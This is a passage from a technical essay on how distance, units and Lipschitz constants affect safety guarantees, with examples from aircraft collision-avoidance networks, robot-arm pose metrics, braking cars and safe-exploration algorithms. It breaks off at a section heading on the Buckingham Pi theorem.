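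Stating a property in physical terms also lets experts check whether it is right. One property required that reporting no conflict should never be the worst option when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed for 35 of the 36 networks tested, but this was later judged acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. Another property failed because a network's output differed from the original table, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address this error. Both failures describe identifiable encounters, which a failure within δ = 0.05 does not do until someone converts δ to physical units.

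However, a region covers only the cases its writer included. The head-on property includes relative headings from 3.10 to π but omits their mirror images, from −π to −3.10, so it covers an intruder at a relative heading of 178° but not one at −178°. The writer can correct this by adding the second interval, without deciding how many feet equal a radian.

The set of states within δ is itself a region, because it limits each input separately, but its sides are chosen differently. Reluplex accepts a separate limit for every input, so a tester could replace δ with, say, the error of each sensor. The tester would then check whether measurement errors of 100 feet, 2° and 10 feet per second can change the advice. Like the separate sensitivities for a machine's position, velocity and temperature, these tolerances don't need to share a unit.

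According to Ren and colleagues, *DeepSafe* (2017) groups inputs into clusters to find regions where the network should be consistent, then uses Reluplex to check them. This avoids using one fixed δ for all states, but grouping inputs by similarity still depends on the scale of each input.

### Faster proofs and a collision

Proofs about these networks have become much faster. Katz and colleagues took 394,517 seconds to prove one of the ten properties for 41 networks, an average of 2.7 hours each, and their attempts on four more timed out. In *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025), the fastest tool took one to three seconds on many of the ACAS Xu problems.

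Newer tests can also measure how often the advice changes, which is more informative than a yes or no. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) computes bounds on the probability of each of the five possible outputs when the inputs vary around a given state. Its ACAS Xu test varies only the distance and direction of the intruder, each by up to 5% of its range. For the ranges above, that is 3,038 feet and 18°, and 18° is a large change in direction for a nearby intruder. The average problem took 21 seconds, compared with 33 minutes for an earlier tool, but faster computation doesn't help to choose the radius.

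A proof about the network's advice in a region also doesn't show that the aircraft will stay apart, since a collision results from a sequence of advice and movement. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) examined the networks together with the motion of both aircraft, working backwards from unsafe states. It assumed that the intruder flies straight at constant speed, that the sensors have no noise and that the aircraft follows all advice immediately. The system was unsafe even under these favourable conditions. This analysis also describes danger as a region of physical states, but it uses the dynamics to find which other states lead there.

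## A robot arm: combining distance and angle

The aircraft networks receive distances and angles as separate inputs. A distance-based guarantee for a robot arm has to combine the two, because the pose of the arm's tool consists of a position and an orientation. Extending the guarantee from a tested pose to nearby ones requires a measure of distance between poses, and two poses usually differ in both.

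### A shift and a turn

Choose a reference point on the tool, such as the place where the arm grips it. The shift is the straight-line distance between the reference point's two positions. The turn is the smallest angle that rotates the tool from one orientation to the other. It lies between 0 and π radians, so headings of −π and π correctly count as the same. The usual formula is

d = √(shift² + ℓ² · turn²).

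The first term is in square metres, so the second must be too. An angle in radians is an arc length divided by a radius and has no unit, so ℓ must be a length. A turn then counts as much as the distance it moves a point at radius ℓ. With ℓ = 0.5 m, a turn of 0.1 rad counts as 5 cm, the distance it moves a tool tip half a metre from the axis. With ℓ = 0.05 m, it counts as 5 mm, which is right for a tip 5 cm from the axis. The choice of ℓ therefore determines whether this turn counts as more or less than a 2 cm shift.

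If a program leaves out ℓ, its units set the value implicitly. Metres and radians give ℓ = 1 m. Millimetres and radians give ℓ = 1 mm, so turning the tool to face backwards counts as a shift of about 3 mm. Metres and degrees give ℓ = 57 m, so turning the tool by one degree counts as a shift of 1 m.

Di Gregorio (2023), in *Metrics proposed for measuring the distance between two rigid-body poses*, weights the turn and the shift separately in the formula and calls the result "intrinsically arbitrary". The review also describes a benchmark by Rico-Martinez and Duffy, in which a square plate with sides of length 1 either turns by 5° or moves by 5, 3 and 2 along the three axes, a total of 6.16. A sensible distance must be much larger for the move than for the turn. Since 5° is 0.0873 rad, ℓ must be much smaller than 6.16/0.0873, or about 71 plate sides. For a 10 cm plate, that is about 7 m, which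 rules out raw metres and degrees (ℓ of about 57 m) but allows both 1 cm and 50 cm.

No single characteristic length ℓ suits every body. According to Di Gregorio, Rico-Martinez showed that whenever one displacement has a larger turn than another, there is a body large enough to move farther under the first. For example, a turn of 0.1 rad moves a point farther than a 1 m shift does if the point is more than about 10 m from the axis. Rico-Martinez and Duffy concluded that a characteristic length is in general a spurious concept.

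### Moving the reference point

The shift also depends on the reference point. *On Well-Defined Kinematic Metric Functions* (Lin and Burdick, 2000) compares two fixtures that hold a triangular part during drilling. The drill turns the part by the same small angle δ in both fixtures, but about different points, a distance a apart. With the reference point at the first centre of rotation, the displacement is ℓδ in the first fixture and δ√(a² + ℓ²) in the second, so the first fixture seems to hold the part better. Moving the reference point to the second centre makes the second fixture seem better, for every ℓ.

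The same effect can change a safety decision. Suppose a tool has a sharp tip 0.5 m from the grip, ℓ is 0.05 m, and the tool turns by 0.1 rad about the grip. If the reference point is at the grip, the shift is zero and the distance is 0.5 cm. If it is at the tip, the distance is 5.0 cm. A certified radius of 1 cm covers the turn in the first case but not the second.

Each description needs its own Lipschitz constant. Suppose the risk rises by at most k for each metre the tip moves. With the reference point at the tip, L is at most k. With the reference point at the grip, the tip can move by as much as shift + 0.5·turn, and L can be as large as

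k · √(1 + (0.5/ℓ)²),

which is about 10k for ℓ = 0.05 m. An engineer who moves the reference point from the tip to the grip and keeps the old L may underestimate the slope by a factor of ten.

### Why no distance suits every frame

A pose relates a fixed frame of reference, such as a corner of the workshop, to a body frame that moves with the tool. Roboticists call a distance between poses bi-invariant if it doesn't depend on the choice of either frame. The formula with ℓ depends on the choice of body frame, as the fixtures show, but not on the choice of fixed frame.

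No choice of ℓ can fix this. A Riemannian metric assigns a size to every small motion, using squares and products of its velocity components, and defines the distance between two poses as the length of the shortest path between them. Lin and Burdick credit Loncaric with proving that no Riemannian metric on rigid motions in three dimensions is bi-invariant, and Park with proving the same for all differentiable distances. Park's 1995 paper, *Distance Metrics on the Rigid-Body Motions with Applications to Mechanism Design*, adds that physical space has no natural length scale, so any distance between poses depends on a chosen length.

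A Riemannian metric on rigid motions can't be bi-invariant, because a body's linear velocity depends on the choice of reference point. In *Hyperbolic Pseudoinverses for Kinematics in the Euclidean Group*, Donelan and Selig give the rule for changing frames. If a body turns at rate ω and its reference point has velocity v, moving the origin by t adds t × ω to v. For a tool that turns at 0.1 rad/s about its reference point, v is zero. If the reference point is instead 10 m from the axis, the linear velocity is 1 m/s, and at a kilometre it is 100 m/s. These are all the same motion, so a bi-invariant metric would have to give them the same size. But as the reference point moves farther from the axis, the linear velocity grows without limit while the turn rate stays the same, and any Riemannian size grows with it.

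A similar argument works for finite displacements if the distance varies continuously with the pose. A turn by a small angle θ about an axis 1/θ metres away moves the tool about one metre sideways. As θ shrinks and the axis recedes, the displacement approaches a pure shift of one metre. If the distance doesn't depend on the choice of frames, each of these turns is as large as a turn by θ about an axis through the tool, and that size shrinks to zero. The one-metre shift would then have size zero, but a metric must give different poses a positive distance. The identity metric isn't continuous, so the argument doesn't apply to it, but it certifies only the tested pose.

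Donelan and Selig state that the only quadratic formulas that stay the same under every change of frame are the combinations of ω·ω and ω·v. Both terms are zero when ω is zero, so any such formula would give a distance of zero for a tool that slides across the room without turning.

So the distance must depend somewhat on the body frame. Lin and Burdick argue that this is acceptable, because a well-defined distance must be independent of the fixed frame but need not be bi-invariant. *Defining the Pose of any 3D Rigid Object and an Associated Distance* (2016) describes the practical approach of choosing one frame on the object and always using it.

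Requiring a metric to be independent of the fixed frame doesn't determine its weights. *Roto-Translation Invariant Metrics on Position-Orientation Space* (2025) classifies the possible metrics for a position and a direction, which together describe a drill whose spin about its own axis doesn't matter. Five weights remain free: one for motion along the drill, one for motion across it, one for tilting, and two for combinations of shifting and tilting. For full poses, Di Gregorio reports a proof by Zefran, Kumar and Croke that only metrics with one weight for turning and one for shifting are compatible with physically correct accelerations. This requirement doesn't determine the ratio of the two weights, which is ℓ².

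### The dispute over hybrid control

Roboticists argued about this problem in the 1980s, over how to control an arm that touches something. A robot that writes with a pen has to control the force perpendicular to the paper and the position along it. *Hybrid Position/Force Control of Manipulators* (Raibert and Craig, 1981) proposed a simple scheme. The engineer attaches a frame to the task and lists its six directions, three of translation and three of rotation. A selection matrix contains a 1 for each force-controlled direction and a 0 for each position-controlled direction.

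Raibert and Craig, following earlier work by Mason, described these as "two orthogonal sets". They tested the scheme with two joints of an arm whose hand pressed against a movable table. The robot controlled force perpendicular to the surface and position along it. Both directions were translations, so the experiment could not expose a problem with combining lengths and angles.

Two lists of numbers are orthogonal if the products of their matching entries add up to zero. For motions that include turning, this sum adds products of linear speeds to products of turn rates. Suppose two motions advance at 1 m/s along an axis while turning about it at 1 and −1 rad/s. The sum is 1 − 1 = 0 in metres, but 1,000,000 − 1 = 999,999 in millimetres. Orthogonality also depends on the origin. A turn about the origin is orthogonal to any shift. If the origin moves one metre away from the turn's axis, the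 same turn at 1 rad/s has a linear velocity of 1 m/s and is no longer orthogonal to a shift in the direction of that velocity.

Lipkin and Duffy raised the objection in 1988, and Duffy repeated it in a 1990 paper, calling this form of hybrid control a fallacy in the title. Donelan and Selig agree that the original formulation was flawed because its filters changed with the coordinates. They also cite Doty and colleagues, who observed that changing the units can change how a performance measure ranks several robots.

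In its simplest use, however, the scheme doesn't depend on units. Inside the task frame, the selection matrix only switches directions on or off, and measuring in millimetres doesn't change which ones are on. Units begin to matter when someone moves the frame. *Unified Impedance and Hybrid Force-Position Controller with Kinestatic Filtering* (Gonzales Marin and Weitschat) gives the example of a peg in a hole. The peg may slide along the hole and turn about the hole's axis, and a filter should remove every other commanded motion. If the frame moves sideways by a distance d, the converted filter contains entries such as d²/(d² + 1), which add a squared length to a pure number.

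Suppose d is 0.5 m and an operator commands a shift of 1 cm across the hole, at right angles to the direction in which the frame moved. The filter should block this command, but it turns the peg about the hole's axis, by 0.004 rad if the program uses metres and by 0.02 rad if it uses millimetres. The error can be worse when the operator commands a tilt of 0.1 rad, because the filter removes the tilt but lets through a 5 cm movement along the hole. This movement comes only from describing the tilt in the moved frame. Gonzales Marin and Weitschat warn that such errors could damage the robot or hurt somebody. They fix the problem by converting the whole filtering operation along with the frame, and the new filter blocks both commands.

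Another repair compares motions with forces. The power that a contact force f and torque τ deliver to a moving tool is f·v + τ·ω. Both terms are in watts, and when the origin moves, the changes in v and τ cancel. A frictionless contact does no work on a motion it permits, so checking for zero power tests whether a motion is compatible with the contact, and the result doesn't depend on units or frames. *A General Contact Model for Dynamically-Decoupled Force/Motion Control* (Featherstone, Sonck Thiebaut and Khatib, 1999) describes a controller built on this principle. In the experiment, two arms held a metal rod about 60 cm long while both its ends touched other objects. The original scheme can't describe this task, because no single frame has axes that fit both contacts.

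The power test identifies the permitted motions and contact forces, but a filter also needs a rule for splitting a command that is partly permitted. Featherstone and colleagues show that the contact alone allows infinitely many ways to split a force, and that the only one that describes the dynamics correctly uses the inertia of the arm and its surroundings. Donelan and Selig instead propose splitting motions with the frame-independent combinations of ω·ω and ω·v. Their method doesn't use inertia, but it fails for some arms, including one with a single sliding joint, because a pure shift has size zero under these combinations.

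The critics were right about the coordinates, but hybrid control remained viable with better filters. Ortenzi, Stolkin and colleagues (2017) reviewed the methods in *Hybrid Motion/Force Control* and concluded that force and motion control can be completely separated. They also noted that most of the doubts about orthogonality concerned inconsistent units.

### Letting mass set the length

Inertia also offers a way to determine ℓ. The kinetic energy of a rigid body is ½mv² + ½Iω², where m is its mass, v is the speed of its centre of mass and I is its moment of inertia about the axis of rotation through that centre. Dividing by ½m gives v² + (I/m)·ω², which has the same form as the pose distance with

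ℓ = √(I/m).

Engineers call this length the radius of gyration. For a uniform one-metre rod that turns about its centre, I = m/12 in SI units and ℓ = 0.29 m.

The resulting distance is the same in every coordinate system. If the rod turns about one end, its centre moves 0.5 m per radian, and the distance per radian is √(0.5² + 0.29²) = 0.58 m. Using the end as the reference point gives a shift of zero and a radius of gyration of 0.58 m, so the distance is again 0.58 m per radian. In general, changing the reference point adds a term to the formula but doesn't change its value. This is consistent with the theorem because the metric uses the body's mass distribution, which determines a centre and usually several lengths, one for each axis. For a thin rod that spins about its own long axis, ℓ is nearly zero.

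The kinetic-energy metric works well for planning and control. *On the Generation of Smooth Three-Dimensional Rigid Body Motions* (Zefran, Kumar and Croke, 1998) builds a system's inertia into the metric to obtain dynamically smooth paths. *A Unified Geometric Approach to Modeling and Control of Constrained Mechanical Systems* (Liu and Li, 2002) uses it to separate force from motion, and tests the method on a six-jointed arm that slides its tool over a sphere. *Geometric Visual Servo Via Optimal Transport* (2025) chooses this metric for a camera-guided robot because no bi-invariant one exists. Shortest paths under this metric have no general formula, so the method approximates the distance while the robot runs.

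Mass matters in these applications because heavy things are hard to move, but it is a poor measure of harm. At 1 m/s, a 5 kg cushion has a hundred times the kinetic energy of a 50 g blade, but the blade is far more likely to injure someone. If a robot holds the cushion in one hand and the blade in the other, moving the cushion by 1 cm counts as much as moving the blade by 10 cm, because the metric weights each squared shift by mass. If moving the blade by 1 cm uses up the safety margin, a sound guarantee in this metric lets the cushion move by only 1 mm.

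A single tool can have the same problem. A tool made of a 1.9 kg handle with a radius of gyration of 5 cm and a uniform 100 g blade that extends 0.5 m from the handle's centre has ℓ ≈ 0.08 m. A turn of 0.1 rad about the centre of mass counts as 0.8 cm, although the tip of the blade moves 4.9 cm. L has to make up for the difference, and inertia gives no information about L.

### Choosing a length in practice

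Many programs set ℓ to a characteristic length, such as the size of the object, or to one unit. *Distance Metrics on the Rigid-Body Motions* had already shown how much the weights matter in mechanism design problems, and *A Distance Metric for Finite Sets of Rigid-Body Displacements* (2006) still called it an open question how to define a useful metric given the choice of frames and units. Its method approximates each pose by a rotation in a space with one more dimension, which also requires a length scale to convert shifts into angles.

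Recent machine-learning work on rigid poses often counts one radian of rotation as one unit of length. *SE(3)-Stochastic Flow Matching for Protein Backbone Generation* (2023) weights rotation and translation equally and calls this "a simple choice". *SE(3) diffusion model with application to protein backbone generation* (2023) uses the same weighting, partly because it lets the mathematics treat the two separately. A radian then counts as one ångström or one nanometre, depending on the data, though a nanometre is ten times as long. In robotics, *Riemannian Real-Time Optimization for Robotics* (2026) also combines the standard metrics for rotation and translation. Combining them this way may do little harm when a program only needs some consistent distance to optimize.

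Measuring how far the points of the body move avoids the need for ℓ. Di Gregorio describes a family of distances by Kazerounian and Rastegar that average the squared movement over the whole body. They depend on neither frame, because changing a frame doesn't change which points belong to the body. The average needs a square root to be a metric. Without it, a shift of 2 m counts as 4 while two shifts of 1 m count as 2 in total, which breaks the triangle inequality. A small part of the body can also move far while the average stays low, and Di Gregorio notes that it is hard to tell how far any single point may move when only the average has a limit.

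For safety, the largest movement of any hazardous point is more useful than the average. If the risk rises by at most k per metre of that movement, then

change in risk ≤ k · (shift + r · turn),

where r is the distance from the reference point to the farthest hazardous point. This is another sum of separate sensitivities, and an engineer can measure r with a ruler. With k = 2 per metre, a margin of 0.1 and a tip at r = 0.5 m, the tool may shift by up to 5 cm or turn by up to 0.1 rad.

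Someone still has to decide which points are hazardous and how large k is, since a sheathed blade has the same r as a bare one. r also changes whenever the arm changes tools. If the arm picks up a tool with a tip 0.8 m from the grip and keeps the old r, it will still allow turns of up to 0.1 rad, which now move the tip by up to 8 cm.

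## A braking car: combining position and velocity

For the robot arm, an engineer can measure how far a turn moves the tip of the tool and use the same conversion factor for every pose. But the right factor for converting a moving car's speed into distance changes with the speed.

Suppose a car is 10 m from a wall and can brake at up to a = 5 m/s². Braking from speed v takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, so the car travels v²/(2a) before it stops. At 5 m/s it needs 2.5 m. At 15 m/s it needs 22.5 m, so a crash is already unavoidable, and full braking only reduces the speed at impact to about 11 m/s. The margin is the distance that remains after stopping:

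h = x − v²/(2a),

where x is the distance to the wall. At 10 m from the wall, h is 7.5 m at 5 m/s and −12.5 m at 15 m/s, and it reaches zero at 10 m/s.

An extra metre of distance always adds a metre of margin, but an extra metre per second of speed removes about v/a metres, which is 1 m at 5 m/s and 3 m at 15 m/s. The distance |Δx| + w·|Δv| uses the same weight w, in seconds, at every speed. Adding the values unweighted in metres and metres per second amounts to setting w = 1 s, which is right at 5 m/s. If speed is in km/h instead, it amounts to w = 3.6 s, which is right at 18 m/s.

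A weight that is too small makes the guarantee unsound. Suppose a test finds that the car is safe 25 m from the wall at 15 m/s, where h = 2.5 m. With w = 1 s and L = 1, the certificate allows the speed to rise by 2.5 m/s, but a car at 17.5 m/s needs 30.6 m to stop. A weight of w = 4 s is large enough for speeds up to 20 m/s, and in this example it limits the rise to 0.6 m/s. At low speeds, however, it is far too cautious. For a car at 2 m/s and 10 m from the wall, it certifies speeds only up to 4.4 m/s, although the car could stop from 10 m/s.

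The engineer can remove the problem by recording the braking distance b = v²/(2a), a nonlinear function of speed, instead of the speed v itself. Then h = x − b, and its slopes with respect to x and b both have size 1 everywhere. This resembles the metric built from the safety value itself, which was useless because it required knowing the safety of untested states. Here the engineer can calculate their safety in advance from the laws of motion, as long as the value used for the deceleration a is correct.

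### Distances measured in seconds

The dynamics can also define a distance without a safety value. *The ideal distance function* (LaValle, 2020) defines the ideal distance between two states as the optimal cost-to-go, the least cost of getting from one to the other without hitting an obstacle. If the cost is time, the distance is in seconds whether positions are in metres or feet, and nobody has to choose how to weight position against velocity.

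This distance is usually asymmetric. Suppose a car moves forward at 10 m/s on an open road and can accelerate at up to 5 m/s² in either direction. By accelerating and then braking, it can be 10 m ahead and back at 10 m/s in 0.9 s. Returning to its original position and velocity takes 8.9 s, because it has to stop, reverse past the starting point, stop again and regain its speed. The triangle inequality still holds, since a detour through a third state can't be faster than the fastest route.

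For a body that starts and ends at rest, the fastest way to move a distance x is to accelerate for the first half and brake for the second. Each half covers x/2 = ½at², so the total time is

2√(x/a).

With a = 5 m/s², moving 1 m takes 0.89 s and moving 1 cm takes 0.089 s, so a distance 100 times shorter takes only ten times less time. Travel time grows with the square root of distance, which is infinitely steep at zero, so a risk that changes by at most 0.1 per second of travel time may have no Lipschitz constant in metres. A risk that has a Lipschitz constant in metres also has one in seconds over any bounded range, because x = at²/4 has the finite slope at/2.

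The calculation is harder with several coordinates because they must all reach their targets at the same moment. LaValle, Sakcak and LaValle solved this problem exactly in *Bang-Bang Boosting of RRTs* (2022) for any number of positions with separate acceleration limits. They found that some arrival times may be impossible. The car at 10 m/s can reach the state 10 m ahead in 0.90 to 1.17 s. To arrive later, it must stop, back up and come forward again, which takes at least 6.83 s. If a second coordinate needs 2 s, the two together need 6.83 s, which is more than either needs alone.

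The cost can also include control effort, as in Webb and van den Berg's *Kinodynamic RRT* (2012), which trades it off against the duration of a movement. Someone must then decide how much effort is equivalent to one second, so the cost again needs a weight, but only one.

### What motion planners gain

Most of the evidence that these distances are useful comes from motion planning. A common method is to grow a rapidly exploring random tree (RRT) by picking a random state, finding the nearest state already in the tree, and extending the tree from there. LaValle and Kuffner applied this method to bodies with momentum in *Randomized Kinodynamic Planning* (2001). One of their examples, shown in LaValle's *A Hovercraft that Translates in a 3D World*, is a spacecraft with three pairs of opposing thrusters and a six-dimensional state.

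In *A Quadratic Regulator-Based Heuristic for Rapidly Exploring State Space*, Glassman and Tedrake (2010) report that LaValle and Kuffner expected even approximate cost-to-go distances to improve planning dramatically. Glassman and Tedrake use two bricks sliding on a frictionless line to explain why Euclidean distance does badly. Both bricks are at the same Euclidean distance from a target state, but one is moving towards it and the other away. A planning program using that distance may therefore waste effort on the brick that is moving away.

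Glassman and Tedrake's distance is the least combination of time and effort needed to reach the target, calculated from a linear approximation of the dynamics near it. To test it, they divided the state space into boxes and counted how many each tree reached. They grew 50 trees of 1,000 states for the brick and 50 trees of 200 states for a pendulum, and in both cases trees using the new distance reached more boxes than trees using Euclidean distance. They found no clear gain for two harder machines, a pendulum on a cart and a two-link pendulum with a motor only at the middle joint, probably because the linear approximation becomes inaccurate too quickly. The comparison also somewhat favours the new distance, because they tuned its effort weight for the best coverage but gave all coordinates equal weight in the Euclidean distance.

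LaValle and colleagues obtained a much larger gain with exact times. Their planner steered a simulated vehicle, whose state consisted of two positions and two velocities, around obstacles. The table gives averages over 1,000 runs.

| Planner | Computing time | States in the tree | Duration of the planned drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RRT, weighted Euclidean distance | 27.0 s | 1,589 | 312 s |
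| RRT with exact minimum times | 0.017 s | 58 | 127 s |

The original planner weighted velocity 17.32 times as much as position. The new planner was about 1,560 times faster on this map, and about 840 and 370 times faster on two others. LaValle and colleagues also replaced the steering method, which had tried each acceleration in a fixed list for 5 s, so the new distance accounts for only part of the speedup.

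These experiments measure speed and coverage, so they provide little evidence about safety guarantees. A planner checks every path for collisions before using it, so a poor distance wastes time but doesn't let a colliding path through. LaValle (2020), in *Distance function issues*, notes that planners generally perform worse as the distance departs from the true cost-to-go, but that weighted Euclidean distances are enough to solve many hard problems. Computing the ideal distance is at least as hard as solving the planning problem.

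Two states can be a short time apart but differ in safety. A car 10.4 m from the wall at 9.9 m/s has a margin of 0.6 m. If it accelerates for 0.04 s, it is 10.0 m from the wall at 10.1 m/s, and the margin is −0.2 m. The second state is 0.04 s from the first, but the distance back is infinite because the car can no longer avoid the wall. The distance from the new state to a known safe state is therefore more useful for safety. Any finite value is good enough, so we only need to check whether a route exists, which doesn't require computing a distance.

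### The region from which a crash is avoidable

Reachability analysis computes all the states from which a machine can still avoid a stated hazard. On a grid of states, it works as follows:

1. Mark every state in which the hazard has occurred, such as the car touching the wall at speed.
2. Mark every state in which each available action could lead to a marked state.
3. Repeat step 2 until no new states appear.

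The unmarked states are the ones from which the machine can stay safe forever. If wind or the road surface can affect the next state, step 2 assumes the worst outcome within stated limits. In the continuous version, engineers solve a differential equation for the smallest safety margin the machine will reach if it is controlled as well as possible. For a car moving towards a wall, this is h, the smallest future distance to the wall under the best possible driving.

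A barrier function uses such a margin to correct a controller while the machine runs. The controller may reduce h, but only at a limited rate:

dh/dt ≥ −α·h,

where α is a constant in units of one per second. If the car accelerates towards the wall at rate u, then dh/dt = −v − v·u/a, and the condition becomes

u ≤ −a + a·α·h/v.

At 5 m/s and 10 m from the wall, the car may accelerate at up to 2.5 m/s² if α = 1 per second, but must brake at 1.25 m/s² or more if α = 0.5 per second. When h reaches zero, both values of α require full braking, which keeps h at zero until the car stops, so h never becomes negative.

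Changing coordinates leaves this region unchanged, like the regions of encounters for the aircraft networks, if the engineer also converts a and the wall's position. The barrier condition also stays the same, because h and its rate of change have the same physical values in every description. Replacing h with another function of the same sign does change the condition. With h³ and α = 1, the region is the same, but the car that could accelerate at 2.5 m/s² now has to brake at 2.5 m/s².

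These methods replace the choice of a distance with a model of the dynamics, limits on disturbances, and a definition of the hazard. If the road may slope down towards the wall by up to 5%, for example, gravity can reduce the braking deceleration by about 0.5 m/s², and the margin at 9 m/s and 10 m from the wall falls from 1.9 m to 1.0 m. If the slope may be steeper than the stated limit, or if a child steps in front of the wall, the computed region no longer guarantees that the car will avoid a collision.

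### Where a metric returns

The region determines whether a state is safe, but comparing how safe two states are requires a scale. A car 10 m from the wall at 5 m/s has a margin of 7.5 m and could go 5 m/s faster before a crash became unavoidable. A car 40 m away at 17 m/s has a larger distance margin of 11.1 m but could go only 3 m/s faster. The second car is safer if the wall's position is the main uncertainty, and the first is safer if the main uncertainty is speed. Setting separate error limits for position and speed avoids having to choose a scale. If the position may be wrong by 0.5 m and the speed by 0.5 m/s, the car needs a margin of about 1 m at 5 m/s and 2 m at 15 m/s.

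Checking a continuous region on a grid also requires distances, because the check has to cover the states between the grid points. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017) applies such a check to a controller that must return a machine to a target state. It uses a Lyapunov function, a quantity similar to energy that falls at every step until the machine reaches the target. As in the earlier grid test, the function must fall by more than L·τ at every grid point, where τ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point.

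Berkenkamp and colleagues measure τ in the 1-norm, which adds the differences in all coordinates, so for a car it would add metres to metres per second. Their L combines the constants of the Lyapunov function (L_v), the dynamics (L_f) and the controller (L_π):

L = L_v·L_f·(L_π + 1) + L_v.

If all three are 2, L is 14. A finer grid reduces the required fall but takes longer to check.

### Learning the region under an uncertain model

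When a machine's dynamics are unknown, it has to learn the safe region while staying inside it. Berkenkamp and colleagues start with a controller that is safe near the target, collect data only inside the certified region, and enlarge that region as their statistical model improves. Their simulated inverted pendulum never fell over during learning.

*On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) examines how far such a process can go. Its model lists every next state that is still possible for each state and action. The algorithm computes the largest region that is safe under all these possibilities, tries every action that stays within the region, and uses the results to rule out possibilities elsewhere. It repeats these steps until neither the region nor the model changes.

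The region is defined without using distance, but distance is used to rule out possibilities outside it. Yang and colleagues prove that the region can't grow unless the model's uncertainty decreases for states outside it, where the machine has collected no data. They conclude that some form of continuity is necessary, and assume that the dynamics are Lipschitz in Euclidean distance. A known equation with an unknown constant can also reduce this uncertainty. If h = x − v²/(2a) is correct, one braking test at 5 m/s measures a and so determines the margin at 15 m/s, however far apart the two states are.

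The first experiment uses a body with position, velocity and a controlled acceleration, all in whole numbers. At each step, the position changes by the velocity and the velocity changes by the acceleration. The true Lipschitz constant is √3 ≈ 1.73. The table shows what share of the largest possible region the algorithm found for different values of L.

| Assumed L | Share of the region found | Rounds until it stopped |
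|---|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% | 8 |
| 1.90 | 100% | 10 |
| 2.00 | 1.08% | 2 |
| 2.50 | 0.84% | 1 |

An overestimate of 15% stops the exploration almost completely. The whole-number grid probably explains why this happens at exactly L = 2. Neighbouring states are 1 apart, so a recorded move rules out outcomes 2 units away from its own result only when L is below 2.

The true constant again depends on the unit of position. If all position numbers become ten times larger and the others stay the same, the constant rises to 10.1, and the value of 2.00, which was overcautious before, becomes far too small.

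In another experiment, with a pendulum, Yang and colleagues describe each state by its position on the grid. One grid step is 0.05 radians in angle or 0.2 radians per second in angular velocity, so these changes count as equal distances, and the grid spacing determines the relative weights of angle and angular velocity. The algorithm found 52% of the largest possible region with L = 3 and less than 9% with L = 4.

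The algorithm broke no safety limit in the experiments, but it depends on a good starting point. In the first experiment it was also given the true dynamics in a small area around rest, and without them it found only 0.04% of the region. When a machine's L is unknown, Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high estimate and lowering it until the result is reasonable, without going below the true value. This is risky because an L that is slightly too low also produces a larger region, and the result doesn't show that L is too low.

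### Safe distances between cars, and ice

On a public road, the obstacle is usually another moving car. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed a set of rules for this setting, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. They argue that no car can guarantee zero accidents in traffic, since a car surrounded by others can't stop them from hitting it. RSS instead aims to ensure that an automated car never causes an accident.

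For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is

v_r·ρ + ½·a_acc·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a_acc)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max),

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes that the front car may suddenly brake at up to b_max. The rear car takes up to ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a_acc during that time, and then brakes at b_min or harder. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the braking distance of the front car. If the front car is a wall and the response is immediate, only v_r²/(2·b_min) remains, and the actual gap minus the safe gap is h.

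Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that responds in this way whenever the gap becomes too small will never hit the car in front, as long as the front car doesn't brake harder than b_max or drive backwards. When two cars drive towards each other, the safe gap is instead the sum of both cars' response and braking distances. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies the two cases separately, assuming that a car must stop before it changes direction.

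The proof depends on these assumed values. Suppose both cars drive at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s, a_acc = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². The table shows how the safe gap changes with the braking assumptions.

| Assumption | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| Values above | 29 m |
| Front car may brake at 10 m/s² | 34 m |
| Front car may stop instantly | 54 m |
| Ice halves the braking of both cars | 48 m |
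| Ice halves the braking of the rear car only | 73 m |

A rear car that follows the first row is not proven safe in any of the others. Assuming that the front car may stop instantly covers every front car, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this assumption because it would prevent normal traffic. They propose that regulators set the values, including different values for wet roads, ice and snow.

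For the car in front of the wall, halving the available braking to 2.5 m/s² doubles the stopping distance at every speed.

| Speed, 10 m from the wall | h on a dry road | h on ice |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 7.5 m | 5.0 m |
| 9 m/s | 1.9 m | −6.2 m |
| 15 m/s | −12.5 m | −35.0 m |

On ice, the highest safe speed 10 m from the wall falls from 10 m/s to 7.1 m/s. A car travelling at 9 m/s at that point can therefore stop in time on the dry road but not on ice. Its position and speed are the same in both cases, so any distance based only on those two quantities is zero. Adding the available braking a to the state separates the two cases. The margin then changes with a at a rate of v²/(2a²), which at 9 m/s is 1.6 m per m/s² on the dry road and 6.5 m per m/s² on ice. This rate grows without limit as a approaches zero, so no Lipschitz constant covers every possible surface, and someone has to state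 the least grip the car will meet.

To handle curved roads in RSS, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure position along the lane in the usual way but sideways position in lane widths. A car that follows the edge of a widening lane then has no sideways speed, which matches how drivers think about changing lanes. But a sideways acceleration limit of 0.4 lane widths per second squared means 1.4 m/s² in a lane 3.5 m wide and 1.0 m/s² in one 2.5 m wide. Tyre grip doesn't depend on lane width, so an engineer has to convert the limit whenever the width changes.

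## A pendulum described without units

A lane width, unlike a metre, is a scale that comes from the road itself. A pendulum also has its own scales, which engineers can use to describe its motion without units. Its length and the acceleration of gravity define a time, √(length/gravity), which is 0.32 s for a one-metre pendulum. Multiplying an angular velocity of 1 rad/s by this time gives the pure number 0.32, whether engineers measure time in seconds or minutes.

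The resulting number has the same physical meaning for every pendulum. If a pendulum with a rigid rod and no friction passes its lowest point at a dimensionless speed of 2, it has just enough energy to reach the top. That speed is 6.3 rad/s for a one-metre pendulum and 3.1 rad/s for a four-metre one.

### The Buckingham Pi theorem

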